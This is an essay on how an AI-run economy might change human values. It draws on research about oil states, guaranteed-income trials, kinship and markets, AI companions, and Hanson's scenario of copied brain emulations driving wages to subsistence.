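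Some freedoms depend on having one's own income. Divorce, for example, is much easier for someone who can support herself. A government payment to each adult would preserve that independence, but a payment to the head of each household could take it away. Who receives the payments could therefore affect values even if the total amount paid stayed the same.

Education is another possible route. Welzel and Inglehart predicted that China and other autocracies could not become technological leaders while denying people intellectual freedom, because innovation needs creative people. If AI systems did the research, this constraint would weaken, and a government could teach children obedience with less risk to growth. This might not stop emancipative values from spreading, since earlier campaigns of this kind only slowed them.

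Competition over government payments is the most plausible way for lost bargaining power to change values. Duvenaud expects that if people had no other source of income, many would become full-time activists, trying to win larger payments for their own group. His concern is political instability, but Welzel's theory implies that values would change too. People would benefit more from loyalty to their own group and have less reason to support the freedoms of rival groups. They would have less to fight over if a constitution guaranteed everyone the same payment than if politicians could adjust payments for each group.

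Even if everyone received the same payment, people would have a reason to exclude newcomers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud and the host, Rob Wiblin, discuss how children in a fully automated economy would add to the cost of a basic income without producing anything, so a government might limit family size. The same reasoning applies to immigrants. Today they can fill jobs and pay taxes that help support everyone else, but in a fully automated economy they would mainly be more people claiming a share. This would matter less if the economy grew so fast that nobody noticed the cost. Otherwise, a society could remain relaxed about divorce and homosexuality while becoming much less willing to admit immigrants.

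## Where wealth came without work: oil states, lotteries and cash transfers

If people's values depend partly on whether anyone needs their work, the effect may already be visible where people got money without working for it. A few governments get most of their revenue from oil that hardly any of their citizens help to produce, and researchers have given cash to people picked at random. These citizens and cash recipients got richer without their work becoming more valuable. Their cases are some of the best evidence we have on whether money alone changes values, although none closely matches an economy run by AI, because nearly all of these people still live in societies that run on human labour.

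### Oil and democracy

In economics, a *rent* is income far above the cost of producing something, such as the profit on a barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70. A *rentier state* lives largely on rents from abroad. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross takes this definition from Hossein Mahdavy and adds Hazem Beblawi's refinement that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people produce it, while the majority distribute or spend it.

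An economy run by AI would need few people to produce its wealth, much like the energy industry in Trinidad and Tobago. Energy accounts for about 40% of the country's output and 80% of its exports but only 5% of its jobs, according to Pippa Norris's *Mecca or oil?* (2011). An AI economy would resemble an oil state less if private companies owned the AI, as Goldstein and Salib point out.

Ross offers several explanations for why oil might hold back democracy. A government with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, so its citizens have less reason to demand a say. It can also afford larger security forces. Oil may also make a country rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that usually come with growth and make people harder to rule. Ross quotes Inglehart's remark that if wealth automatically brought democracy, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. Only the explanation about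 schooling and jobs involves a change in values, because low taxes and large security forces could keep a ruler in power whatever people believed.

Ross tested the basic claim on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for each country's income, its share of Muslims, whether it was one of the advanced industrial countries, and how democratic it had been five years earlier. Depending on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products, which take many more people to produce, did not.

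Ross's formula predicts that oil wealth causes larger losses in poorer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds an oil field that earns $10 billion a year. The predicted loss over five years is 0.93 points if the country's average income was $800 before the discovery, but 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross's finding has the same weakness as the research on income and democracy. When he compared countries only with their own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he mentions in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo focused their critique, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), on this problem. They followed countries as far back as 1800 and found no resource curse.

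Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that this might be true of the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then captured those profits, and they find a pronounced oil curse from about 1980. If their argument also holds for AI, it matters a great deal who collects the profits, as well as how large they are.

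Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* narrows the claim further, arguing that the curse, if there is one, applies almost entirely to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

The economist Caselli tested whether windfalls cause political change by using changes in the price of each country's main export, which the country's own politics can rarely influence. Windfalls had little effect on politics in democracies such as Norway or in very stable autocracies such as Saudi Arabia, but they did affect it in less stable autocracies such as Nigeria.

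So unearned wealth probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but there's little sign that it turns established democracies into autocracies. That is mildly reassuring for rich democracies. But the argument that AI would weaken voters depends on AI making workers unnecessary, which oil never did in Norway.

Oil wealth doesn't reliably make people secure either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had just over $8,000 of resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor.

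Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oman's government faced an organised mass movement that wanted to overthrow it, and used welfare to win people over. In a worldwide comparison, oil states that faced such movements had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that faced none. Separatist movements did not have this effect. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites make concessions when they fear a revolt.

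### Oil and women's jobs

Ross later made a more specific claim about work. Ross (2008), in *Oil, Islam, and Women*, argues that oil, not Islam, explains why so few women in the Middle East have paid jobs or political office:

1. Oil exports push up the exchange rate, which makes imports cheap and shrinks local factories and farms.
2. The new money creates jobs in construction and shops instead.
3. In many developing countries, women work mainly in export factories and farming, while employers shut them out of construction and retail. Women therefore lose jobs while men's wages rise.
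4. Families with higher male wages and more government benefits have less need for a second income.
5. With fewer women working outside the home, fewer of them meet, organise and win political office.

In South Korea, by contrast, industries that employed mostly women produced 70% of export earnings by 1975. Women in those industries began to campaign for labour rights and equality in the 1970s, and women's groups later won reforms to employment and family law.

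In data on 161 countries from 1960 to 2002, Ross found that after a country's oil income rose, women's share of its workforce tended to fall. The finding holds without Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, the two countries that most influence the result. But oil and the other factors he included explained less than 1% of the changes within countries, so the effect is easy to detect but quite small. His figures for parliaments in 2002 suggest that oil matters much more in some places than in others.

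| Women's share of parliamentary seats, 2002 | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| Developing countries elsewhere | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Muslim-majority countries | 5.1% | 10.9% |
| Other developing countries | 14.3% | 14.8% |

Outside the Middle East and the Muslim world, the gap is less than one percentage point. Ross can explain some of this, because he argues that oil harms women's employment only where many jobs are closed to them. The oil boom of the 1970s reduced women's employment in Algeria and Oman, for example, but not in Mexico or Norway.

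The theory also requires men to keep their jobs. If AI replaced both men and women, husbands would not earn higher wages, and only government payments would reduce a wife's need to earn. AI would have effects much more like an oil boom's if it first replaced office workers, many of whom are women, and left men working in construction.

### What people in oil states believe

Ross's study measures seats and jobs but includes no opinion surveys. Norris measured values directly, using World Values Survey data from 1995 to 2007. She built two 100-point scales from the questions in the equality and choice parts of Welzel's index.

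Among oil-rich countries, support for gender equality was 25 points lower in Muslim societies than in non-Muslim ones, compared with a gap of 10 points among other countries. Muslim and non-Muslim societies also differed sharply in their attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce, but oil made no difference to these. After Norris allowed for income, education, religion and other factors, people in countries with more oil were slightly more liberal on both scales. According to Good Authority's *Oil, Islam, and Women Revisited*, Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel also concluded that Islam, not oil, accounts for the differences in opinion.

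Norris is probably right that oil does not make people conservative everywhere, but her evidence doesn't rule out Ross's theory as firmly as she suggests. She controls for whether people have paid work, and people with paid work are more liberal in her data. If oil affects attitudes by keeping women out of work, this control hides part of the effect. The difference between the 25-point and 10-point gaps is also what we would expect if oil slowed change in already conservative societies. However, Norway and Canada, which have some of the highest oil incomes per head, may have widened the 25-point gap by raising the average for non-Muslim oil producers.

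Saudi Arabia is the most informative case for a forecast about AI because its income rose without most of the changes in work that came with rising incomes elsewhere. It is far richer than Egypt or Jordan, but all three were among the most conservative countries on Norris's scales. Its values differed from those of other countries with similar incomes.

Norway, the usual counterexample, added oil to an already working economy. In 1995, fuel exports were worth 13% of its output, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. It was a democracy with an established tax system long before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work. Norway suggests that a liberal society can receive a large unearned income without becoming less liberal, as long as people keep their jobs.

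In both countries, oil wealth seems to have left values close to those of neighbouring countries. If AI wealth worked the same way, getting richer might no longer make conservative societies more tolerant, but it might not make liberal societies less tolerant either. Two countries are weak evidence, and Saudi Arabia may have changed since Norris's surveys ended in 2007. It began letting women drive in 2018.

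Political change is less evident. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme is supposed to make the economy less dependent on oil, but Resonans' *How Democracy Slips on Oil* finds little evidence that it has made the country more democratic. Ross told the magazine that such efforts have had very limited success across the Gulf. The political scientist Michael Herb told it that comparable countries in the region without oil are often undemocratic too, which is a reason not to blame oil for everything.

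### Monthly cash for three years

A lottery win is the clearest example of wealth without work, but it is not much like the income people might receive from AI, because winners chose to buy tickets and a jackpot arrives all at once. Regular payments to people chosen at random are a better comparison. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American guaranteed income pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, of which 35 were randomised trials with published results.

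The research organisation OpenResearch studied a large trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. Non-profit organisations provided the money, so recipients had no reason to thank or blame the government for it.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes reports no significant effect on recipients' voting, party loyalty, trust in institutions or support for democracy. Recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards both their own racial group and others. They also thought better of their state governor, who had nothing to do with the payments, so OpenResearch suspects the money had simply put them in a better mood.

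Richer Americans vote more and hold more conservative economic views. The trial found no effect, and it was large enough that *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* could rule out effects as big as those differences would predict. At least some of the link between income and politics must therefore come from something other than having more money in adulthood.

Cash recipients came to value work slightly more, which few critics of free cash would expect. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on work reports that recipients scored 2% higher on an index of how important work is, built from World Values Survey questions. They also became more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Yet *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that labour-market participation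 fell by 4.1 percentage points and that recipients worked one or two hours less a week.

Interviews suggest a reason. Some recipients had used the money to train, or to live on while they looked for a better job. When they found one, they gave much of the credit to their own work ethic and contrasted themselves with people who would have wasted the cash. After transformative AI there might be no better job to find, so we can't infer from the trial whether people would go on valuing work. It does suggest that receiving unearned money doesn't necessarily make people more generous about giving it to others.

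### Cash and churchgoing

Religion is the only value trend for which several studies have measured the effect of extra cash, and they disagree about its direction. *The Effect of Income on Religiousness* (Buser 2014) used a 2009 rule change in Ecuador, where the government pays $35 a month to the poorest 40% of households. When the government recalculated which households qualified, some families near the cutoff gained the payment and others lost it, almost by chance.

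Buser surveyed 2,645 of these households about two years later. The payment was about 12% of an average household's spending. Families who received it went to church about 1.7 more times a month than similar families who did not. They may also have been more likely to join an evangelical church, although that result depends on the statistical method. But they didn't rate themselves as any more religious. Buser compares churches to social clubs, where taking part costs time and money, so people do it more when they can afford to.

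Silveus and Stoddard (2020), in *Identifying the causal effect of income on religiosity*, found the opposite in the United States. They studied a tax credit for low-paid workers that varies between states, over time and with the number of children. Among people who attended services at all, an extra $1,000 a year led to about one fewer service a year, from an average of 16, possibly because American congregations help members in trouble and people with more money need less of this help. Silveus and Stoddard also cite a study of the 1997 financial crisis in Indonesia, in which families who lost more income took up more Koran study.

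The Ecuador study is closer to a world in which income doesn't depend on work, because Americans have to earn wages to get the tax credit. But in both countries, extra money changed how often people went to services and had little or no effect on how religious they were. If AI made people richer, church attendance could rise or fall without much change in belief, so attendance alone could easily mislead a forecaster.

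### Why the cash trials and the oil states can disagree

The trials suggest that extra money has little effect on values, while oil states differ greatly from other countries with similar incomes. Both results can be right because the money changed different things in the trials than in the oil states.

| | Cash trials | Oil states |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets richer | A few households among unchanged neighbours | A whole country, or only the ruler's circle |
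| What else changes | Very little | Taxes, public jobs, security forces and industries |
| How long it lasts | Three years in the largest trial described here | Decades, including people's childhoods |
| Main weakness | Too small and short to change a society | The countries already differed before they had oil |

Welzel's theory predicts weak results from the trials, because it holds that people's values depend more on what most people in their country have than on any advantage they have over others. Norris found a similar pattern for religion. Living in a mostly Muslim country predicted attitudes to women better than being a Muslim did. If people take many of their values from those around them, giving $1,000 a month to everyone in a town might change their values, even if giving it to only one person would hardly change hers.

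Inglehart's theory emphasises childhood, but everyone who received the American payments was already an adult. Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years, so they still had to plan for a life of work.

Oil wealth lasts long enough to affect whole generations, but we can't see how the same countries would have developed without it. Tribes and religion shaped society on the Arabian Peninsula long before oil did, as parliament did in Norway, so some of what looks like the effect of unearned wealth is surely much older.

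Most citizens of oil states are not idle either. Many have government jobs, which may exist mainly to share out the oil money but still bring status and a daily routine. Resonans cites research by Steffen Hertog showing that Gulf states leave many everyday jobs to migrants who have no political voice. In this respect, Gulf citizens are the closest existing match for people whose work has been taken over by machines. But citizens who grow up ranking above migrants may learn attitudes to outsiders that they would not learn from living with machines.

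Oil is also valuable only because other countries need it. Gulf states sell it to societies that still depend on educated workers, and they hire experts from those societies and send students to their universities. Gulf rulers know that the oil may run out or lose its buyers, which gives them a reason to prepare their people for other work. If AI could do that work too, and every country used it, the rulers would lose that reason.

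## Family, markets and cities

Moral universalism, or equal concern for strangers, may depend more on people's family ties, whom they trade with and where they live than on how much money they have. Giving someone $1,000 a month doesn't change these conditions. AI could change all of them, though mostly indirectly.

### From clans to strangers

*Kinship intensity* is how far a society organises itself around extended families, clans and marriage between relatives. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) measured it with an index of five customs: marrying cousins, polygamy, sharing a home with the extended family, belonging to a clan, and marrying within the local community. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of the four researchers, later built a book around their explanation of why these customs matter.

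In a society of clans, a young man may get his land, his house and his wife through his relatives. He gains by being loyal to them, not by being fair to outsiders at their expense. If the clan breaks up, he has to find an employer, a lender and a wife among people who owe him nothing. He now gains from trusting strangers and from a reputation for treating them fairly. His children grow up with these habits and learn them as the right way to behave.

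Schulz and colleagues think this happened in medieval Europe because of the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church. It banned polygamy and marriage between cousins, at one point even sixth cousins, and often required newly married couples to set up their own homes. By 1500, people in much of Europe lived in small households with weak ties to their wider kin.

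To test the theory, Schulz and colleagues collected 24 measures of individualism, conformity and treatment of strangers, ranging from survey answers to blood donations and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. Across countries, 33 of 34 correlations between kinship intensity and these measures were in the predicted direction, and 29 were statistically significant. After adjusting for geography, a rise of one standard deviation in kinship intensity was associated with a change of 0.23 to 0.61 standard deviations in four of the measures, including how much people trust outsiders compared with family, friends and neighbours.

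The pattern also appeared between regions of the same European country and among the adult children of immigrants. Those whose parents came from places with weaker kinship ties trusted strangers more than other immigrants' children in the same country did.

Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, found much the same using descriptions of 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups. Societies descended from groups with loose kinship favour insiders less and put more weight on universal values. Loose kinship brought no visible economic advantage until the Industrial Revolution, when one suddenly appeared. In Enke's model, new technology raised the gains from cooperating with strangers, so societies that already taught universal values benefited most, and others had more reason to start teaching them.

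### Doubts about the kinship theory

Neighbouring countries share ancestors, languages and customs, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) warn that comparisons between countries often don't account for this and so produce too many false positives.

Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, repeated the analysis of the Church using a family tree of languages to account roughly for shared ancestry. Each century under the Western Church was associated with 0.23 standard deviations less kinship intensity before this adjustment and 0.06 after it. They also object that the measure of Church exposure counts only the years when leaders applied the Church's marriage rules, and that societies where kinship ties were already weak may have been readier to accept those rules.

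These objections are mainly about why European families changed. A forecast about AI depends more on whether family structure changes values, which it could do even if the Church had little effect on European families. Shared ancestry could also inflate the link between family structure and values, which Passmore and Watts didn't retest. The comparison of immigrants' children is harder to dismiss, because they live under the same laws and in the same economy. But parents pass on religion and much else along with their family customs.

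### Markets

Passmore and Watts point out that in modern cases, markets often loosen family ties. Wages let people support themselves and move away for work, and relatives who expect help can become a burden. Trade could also affect values directly by giving people reasons to deal fairly with outsiders.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for this effect in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He counted how many of 30 market-related concepts, such as "trade" and "profit", appeared in each society's tales. He then compared mentions of universal values, such as fairness and tolerance, with mentions of group values, such as family and obedience. Societies that scored one standard deviation higher on the market index scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism. The correlation also held when he compared societies less than 100 km apart.

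People with universal values might simply trade more, so Enke isolated the differences in market exposure that came from old trade routes and from the variety of local environments, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange. The estimated effect grew to between 1.3 and 1.8 standard deviations, three to four times its original size. Some of that increase may reflect the use of word counts, a crude measure that blurs the original relationship and can't distinguish a tale that praises fairness from one that mocks it. Trade routes also carried preachers, and Enke followed the method of a study of how trade helped Islam to spread, so his estimate may include some effects of religion.

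Experiments in 13 villages in Greenland measured behaviour by giving 543 people chances to break rules. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), villagers who took part in the market economy treated strangers and fellow villagers the same way, while the others treated fellow villagers better. The comparison is within villages, so local history can't explain the difference, but people who are comfortable with strangers may be more likely to choose market work.

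### A direct test of universalism

Trust and folklore are indirect evidence about universalism. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, measured it more directly in a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries in 2020 and early 2021. Interviewers asked people to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and someone closer, such as a relative, friend or neighbour. They also asked them to divide it between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. Respondents couldn't keep any of the money.

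In the simplest version of the model behind the survey, the stranger's share is

*α*ₛ / (*α*ₛ + *α*ᵢ)

where *α*ₛ is the weight a person gives to the stranger's welfare and *α*ᵢ is the weight given to the insider's. Someone who cares three times as much about her brother as about a stranger gives the stranger $250 and scores 25. Someone who cares equally about both scores 50, even if he cares very little about either. The score therefore measures impartiality, not generosity.

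Average universalism scores ranged from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Richer countries scored slightly lower (a correlation of −0.24), contrary to the common belief that they are the most universalist. Richer people also scored slightly lower than poorer people in the same country. City dwellers were more universalist than rural residents in rich Western countries, but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. The higher trust among Greek city dwellers may therefore not be typical of poorer countries.

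The evidence for democracy is better. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups within each country, relying on countries having become more or less democratic at different times. Each extra point of democracy on a ten-point scale, averaged over a person's life, was associated with 0.38 points more universalism. A lifetime in a full democracy rather than a full autocracy would therefore add about 4 points, a fifth of the gap between China and Ethiopia. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist than other migrants living in the same place, but only towards strangers within their country of residence.

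The survey thus tentatively supports democracy over income as a cause of universalism. About 7% of respondents gave strangers so much more than insiders that Cappelen and colleagues concluded these people had reversed their answers by mistake, and switched the answers back. Without this correction, the comparison of age groups is not statistically significant. The survey also can't completely rule out income. People who had lived through more prosperous times seemed somewhat fairer to foreigners, although this result became too uncertain to rely on once the analysis allowed for education, current income and other characteristics.

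Countries with tighter traditional kinship were only slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.18). This link is weaker than the theory suggests and could be due to chance. The correlation strengthened to −0.42 after adjusting for income, but the adjusted figure is hard to interpret if, as Enke argues, loose kinship helped countries become rich.

Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether universalism has been rising. Younger people were more universalist than older people in almost every country, which could mean that universalism is rising across generations or that people become more partial as they age. So there may be no trend in universalism for AI to break.

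### Needing neither relatives nor strangers

According to the kinship theory, people who no longer need their relatives depend on strangers instead. AI could change that, because someone with a secure income from the state and machines to grow her food, treat her illnesses and repair her house might need very little from relatives or strangers. No society has lived this way, so any prediction about the values of one that did is conjecture.

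Enke's model suggests that parents would have less reason to teach universal values if cooperation with strangers no longer brought large gains. The effect of automation would depend largely on how markets shape values. Enke suggests that people may learn fairness from profitable dealings with others, or from the courts and political institutions that accompany markets. Those institutions could remain even if people no longer worked. But in his folklore data, they were associated with less universalism, which favours the first possibility and makes automation more of a threat to universal values.

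Losing contact with others through shopping would probably matter less than losing it through work. Many people already buy things without speaking to anyone, but most working adults spend their days cooperating with unrelated colleagues. People without jobs could still meet strangers through sport, travel or volunteering, but they would be freer to avoid anyone they disliked, so they might get less practice at cooperating with people unlike themselves.

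AI could also make relatives more important. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, notes in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that tight families provide a financial safety net. If people lost their wages and governments failed to replace that income, many would have to rely on relatives again.

The same could happen in rich families. If work earned little and ownership of AI earned a great deal, a young person's prospects would depend mostly on inheritance. Parents would gain a say over whom their children married and how they lived, as landowning families once had. Property rules have affected marriage before. Schulz and colleagues argue that Islamic inheritance customs encouraged marriages between the children of brothers. A guaranteed payment to every adult would weaken parents' influence, but wouldn't remove it if inheritances were much larger.

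Cities could lose people if nobody had to live near a job, but the effect on values would probably be small. If city residents are more open-minded because open-minded people move to cities, they would remain so after leaving. If city life itself makes people more universalist, the survey suggests that this happens mainly in the rich West. Cities might even grow, since people who could live anywhere might choose to be near friends, concerts and possible partners.

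### AI companions and births

AI companions, programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner, have spread quickly among the young. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried one, about half used one at least a few times a month, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Teenagers who try a companion aren't necessarily replacing a friend with it, and the survey didn't measure any effect on how teenagers treat strangers.

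Apart from what they might persuade people to believe, AI companions could affect values in opposite ways, though both effects are conjecture. Someone who gets most of her company from a patient, agreeable program may become less willing to put up with difficult people. But a gay teenager in a hostile family may find it easier to resist his relatives if he can confide in an AI companion.

If AI companions replaced partners, they could also reduce births. AI might equally raise them by giving parents more free time and cheap help with childcare. Very low birth rates predate today's chatbots. South Korea's fertility rate fell below one child per woman in 2018, and Statistics Korea reported a rate of 0.75 for 2024, slightly higher than the year before.

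Fewer births make extended families shrink fast. If every couple has *n* children, and all of them grow up and do the same, each person has 2*n*(*n* − 1) first cousins.

| Children per couple | Siblings | First cousins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A country of only children couldn't rebuild its clans for generations, even if its economy collapsed. People who lost their incomes would have to rely on their parents, and perhaps grandparents, instead of a wide network of relatives. That might make obedience to parents more useful without reviving loyalty to a clan. People in religious communities with large families would still have many cousins to help them, which could make those communities more attractive in hard times.

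### Which values would move first

Most of these conditions change more slowly than income. A worker can lose her wages in a month, but a city's population takes years to move, and its extended families take decades to change in size. AI companions are the exception, since a popular app can reach millions of people within a year or two.

Values would probably respond even more slowly. The children of immigrants in Europe still differ according to the family customs of their parents' homelands. Democracy also seems to affect values through long experience. If a full democracy became a full autocracy for ten years, the lifetime average democracy score of someone who was 40 at the start would fall from 10 to 8. The estimate by Cappelen and colleagues implies that this would lower the person's universalism by less than one point.

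If AI disrupted incomes, attitudes that respond to fear, such as hostility to immigrants, would probably shift first. Views on obedience and independence might follow as young adults depended on their parents for longer. Universalism would probably change last, mostly among people who had grown up with little need to rely on strangers. For the first decade or two, surveys could show growing hostility to immigrants while people remained about as willing as before to split money fairly with a stranger.

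## Competition and the possible return of scarcity

Digital minds could multiply within months, unlike extended families, because making another one would take little more than a computer to run it on. If they multiplied faster than the economy grew, the wealth that AI brought would be temporary, and its effects on values might be too.

### How a source of energy could shape values

The historian Ian Morris (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that a society's values depend on how it gets its energy. He begins in a Greek farming village in 1982, where he saw an old man ride past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man said she didn't have a donkey. The answer shocked Morris, and the question apparently struck the old man as silly.

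Morris thinks the man's values came from a farming society and his own from one that burns coal, oil and gas. In his account, each source of energy limits how people can organise themselves, and each kind of organisation rewards different values. Pitetti (2017), reviewing the book in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, stresses that a community's survival is what counts. Values can therefore spread even if they make most of a community's members worse off.

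| Source of energy | View of hierarchy | View of violence | Why this view of hierarchy would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild plants and animals (foragers) | Prefer equality to most kinds of hierarchy | Fairly tolerant | Bands keep moving, so nobody can pile up property, and unhappy members can leave |
| Domesticated plants and animals (farmers) | Prefer hierarchy | Less tolerant | Farmers stay in one place, divide up the work and need large-scale coordination |
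| Coal, oil and gas (fossil-fuel users) | Prefer most kinds of equality | Very intolerant | Fast-changing economies do better when individuals use their initiative |

The reasons in the last column come from Ranalli's (2016) summary in *Fueling Value Change*. Behaviour seems to fit the column on violence. By very rough estimates, about one in ten foragers may have died violently, compared with one in twenty people in farming societies and fewer than one in a hundred today.

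Morris expects today's values to stop being useful fairly soon and a fourth set to replace them. Ranalli describes two futures from Morris's book. In one, energy use per person keeps growing exponentially and humans turn into something else. In the other, energy use collapses and people return to the values of earlier ages.

According to The Human Journey's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris thinks a few core concerns, such as fairness and preventing harm, recur in every culture in some form. His theory is therefore about changes in what people count as fair. A medieval farmer could care about fairness and still think it right that his lord ate better than he did.

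### Problems with Morris's evidence

A reviewer for the think tank IEET liked the book but thought its data might be the weakest of any of Morris's popular works. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because foragers left no writing and very few farmers could write before the nineteenth century. Morris also examines only hierarchy and violence. He suspects that other values would show similar patterns, and accepts that critics could refute him by showing that they don't. His theory therefore bears directly on democracy and gender equality, but much less on religion or attitudes to homosexuality.

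Ranalli objects that Morris leaves out herding peoples, who prized toughness, loyalty and honour. Herders conquered farmers and became the ruling class in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia, among other places. Farming societies therefore often had two sets of values, and the ruling warriors valued hierarchy and violence much more than the farmers did. Ranalli also rejects Morris's claim that farming societies needed slavery, since many managed without it.

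Ranalli's most useful objection for a forecast is about trading cities such as Athens and Venice, which had some modern values long before anyone burned much coal. Morris says these cities gained extra energy through trade. Ranalli thinks a simpler explanation is that trade rewards initiative and lets people rise in society. If he is right, switching from oil to solar power would change values very little, but an economy that no longer needed human initiative might change them a great deal, regardless of its energy source.

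Hanson makes a similar criticism in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (Overcoming Bias). He says Morris assumes energy is central without comparing it with other explanations, although little else in the book depends on this assumption. He also doubts that competition between societies produced modern values. Foragers and farmers lived close to starvation for hundreds or thousands of generations, so a slightly better culture could displace its neighbours. Industrial societies, however, have existed for fewer than a dozen generations, and few have disappeared.

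The surveys support Hanson on this, since values in rich countries changed while the countries survived. The industrial stage is also close to a single case, because industry spread from north-western Europe, whereas farming began independently in several parts of the world. This makes it hard to tell which modern values suit industry and which merely spread with it.

### Why wealth might revive older habits

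Hanson agrees with Morris that foragers, farmers and industrial people have held different values, but explains the latest change differently. In *Age of Em*, he argues that humans evolved to find forager life natural. Farming required people to do things that felt wrong, such as obeying lords and working long, tedious days. Farming societies got people to do these things through pressure to conform and religions whose gods punished bad behaviour.

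These pressures work best on people with a lot to fear. As industry made people richer, they worried less about hunger or losing their neighbours' support, and moved back towards forager habits. Hanson's examples include more leisure, travel and sexual freedom, and less religion and deference. He makes an exception for work, where people accept more ranking and more detailed orders than most farmers would have, because their incomes depend on it.

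Hanson's view is close to Inglehart's theory that security makes people more tolerant, but it adds a claim about human nature. If Hanson is right, wealth moves people towards whatever they would do without farmers' fears, so the trends have an end point and don't lead to ever greater freedom.

Hanson tested the idea in Overcoming Bias' *Staying Like Foragers* by asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods. The models scored each change as a move towards forager ways, farmer ways or neither. Of the changes from 1926 to 2026 that they could classify, 89% were towards forager ways. The figure was between 59% and 65% in each of the two centuries before that, and 37% between 1400 and 1726.

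The low figure for the earliest period fits the theory, since most people were still poor. But the models both chose and scored the changes, and their training data probably included Hanson's posts. Western incomes also rose several times over between 1826 and 1926, so if wealth is the cause, that century should arguably have scored higher. Hanson also cites better education and communication to explain the past hundred years.

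Hanson expects the trends to continue for a while if people keep getting richer. In Overcoming Bias' *Forage vs Farm Future*, he predicts less war and cruelty, more sexual freedom and more respect for nature. He imagines people living for a time as foragers in virtual forests without predators or famines, while robots support them. AI might speed this up, because people who no longer needed to earn a living could stop putting up with bosses.

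### Why incomes could fall back to subsistence

Hanson does not expect abundance to last. *Keynes' Forager Future* (Overcoming Bias, 2012) responds to a 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people would then stop admiring the love of money. He assumed no important increase in population. Hanson replies that people stay rich only until someone finds a way to increase the population faster than wealth.

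Keynes's prediction survived a fourfold rise in the world's population, because output grew faster still. Humans take about twenty years to raise, however, which limits how fast their numbers can grow. Hanson's book is about minds without that limit. An *em*, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Incomes would fall in four steps:

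1. Someone copies a skilled em. Running the copy costs, say, $2 an hour, and it earns $50.
2. Because each copy brings in more than it costs, companies and ems make more of them.
3. The copies compete for the same work, and wages fall.
4. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage is close to $2.

Cheaper computers wouldn't raise wages for long. If the cost of running an em fell to $1, companies would make more copies until wages approached $1.

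Income per mind could fall even while total wealth grew enormously. Income per mind is total output divided by the number of minds, so if output grows a thousandfold and the number of minds grows ten-thousandfold, average income falls to a tenth of what it was, for example from $10,000 to $1,000.

Hanson guesses that an em economy would double in size about every month. At that rate, output would grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings, in about ten months. The population would need to double roughly every 23 days to grow ten-thousandfold in the same time.

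### Whether poor ems would think like farmers

Hanson's theory predicts that low incomes would bring back the pressures that shaped farmers. He expects ems to be more religious and hard-working than people today, and their society to be less democratic and more divided by class. For example, religious ems might find it easier to accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves became available.

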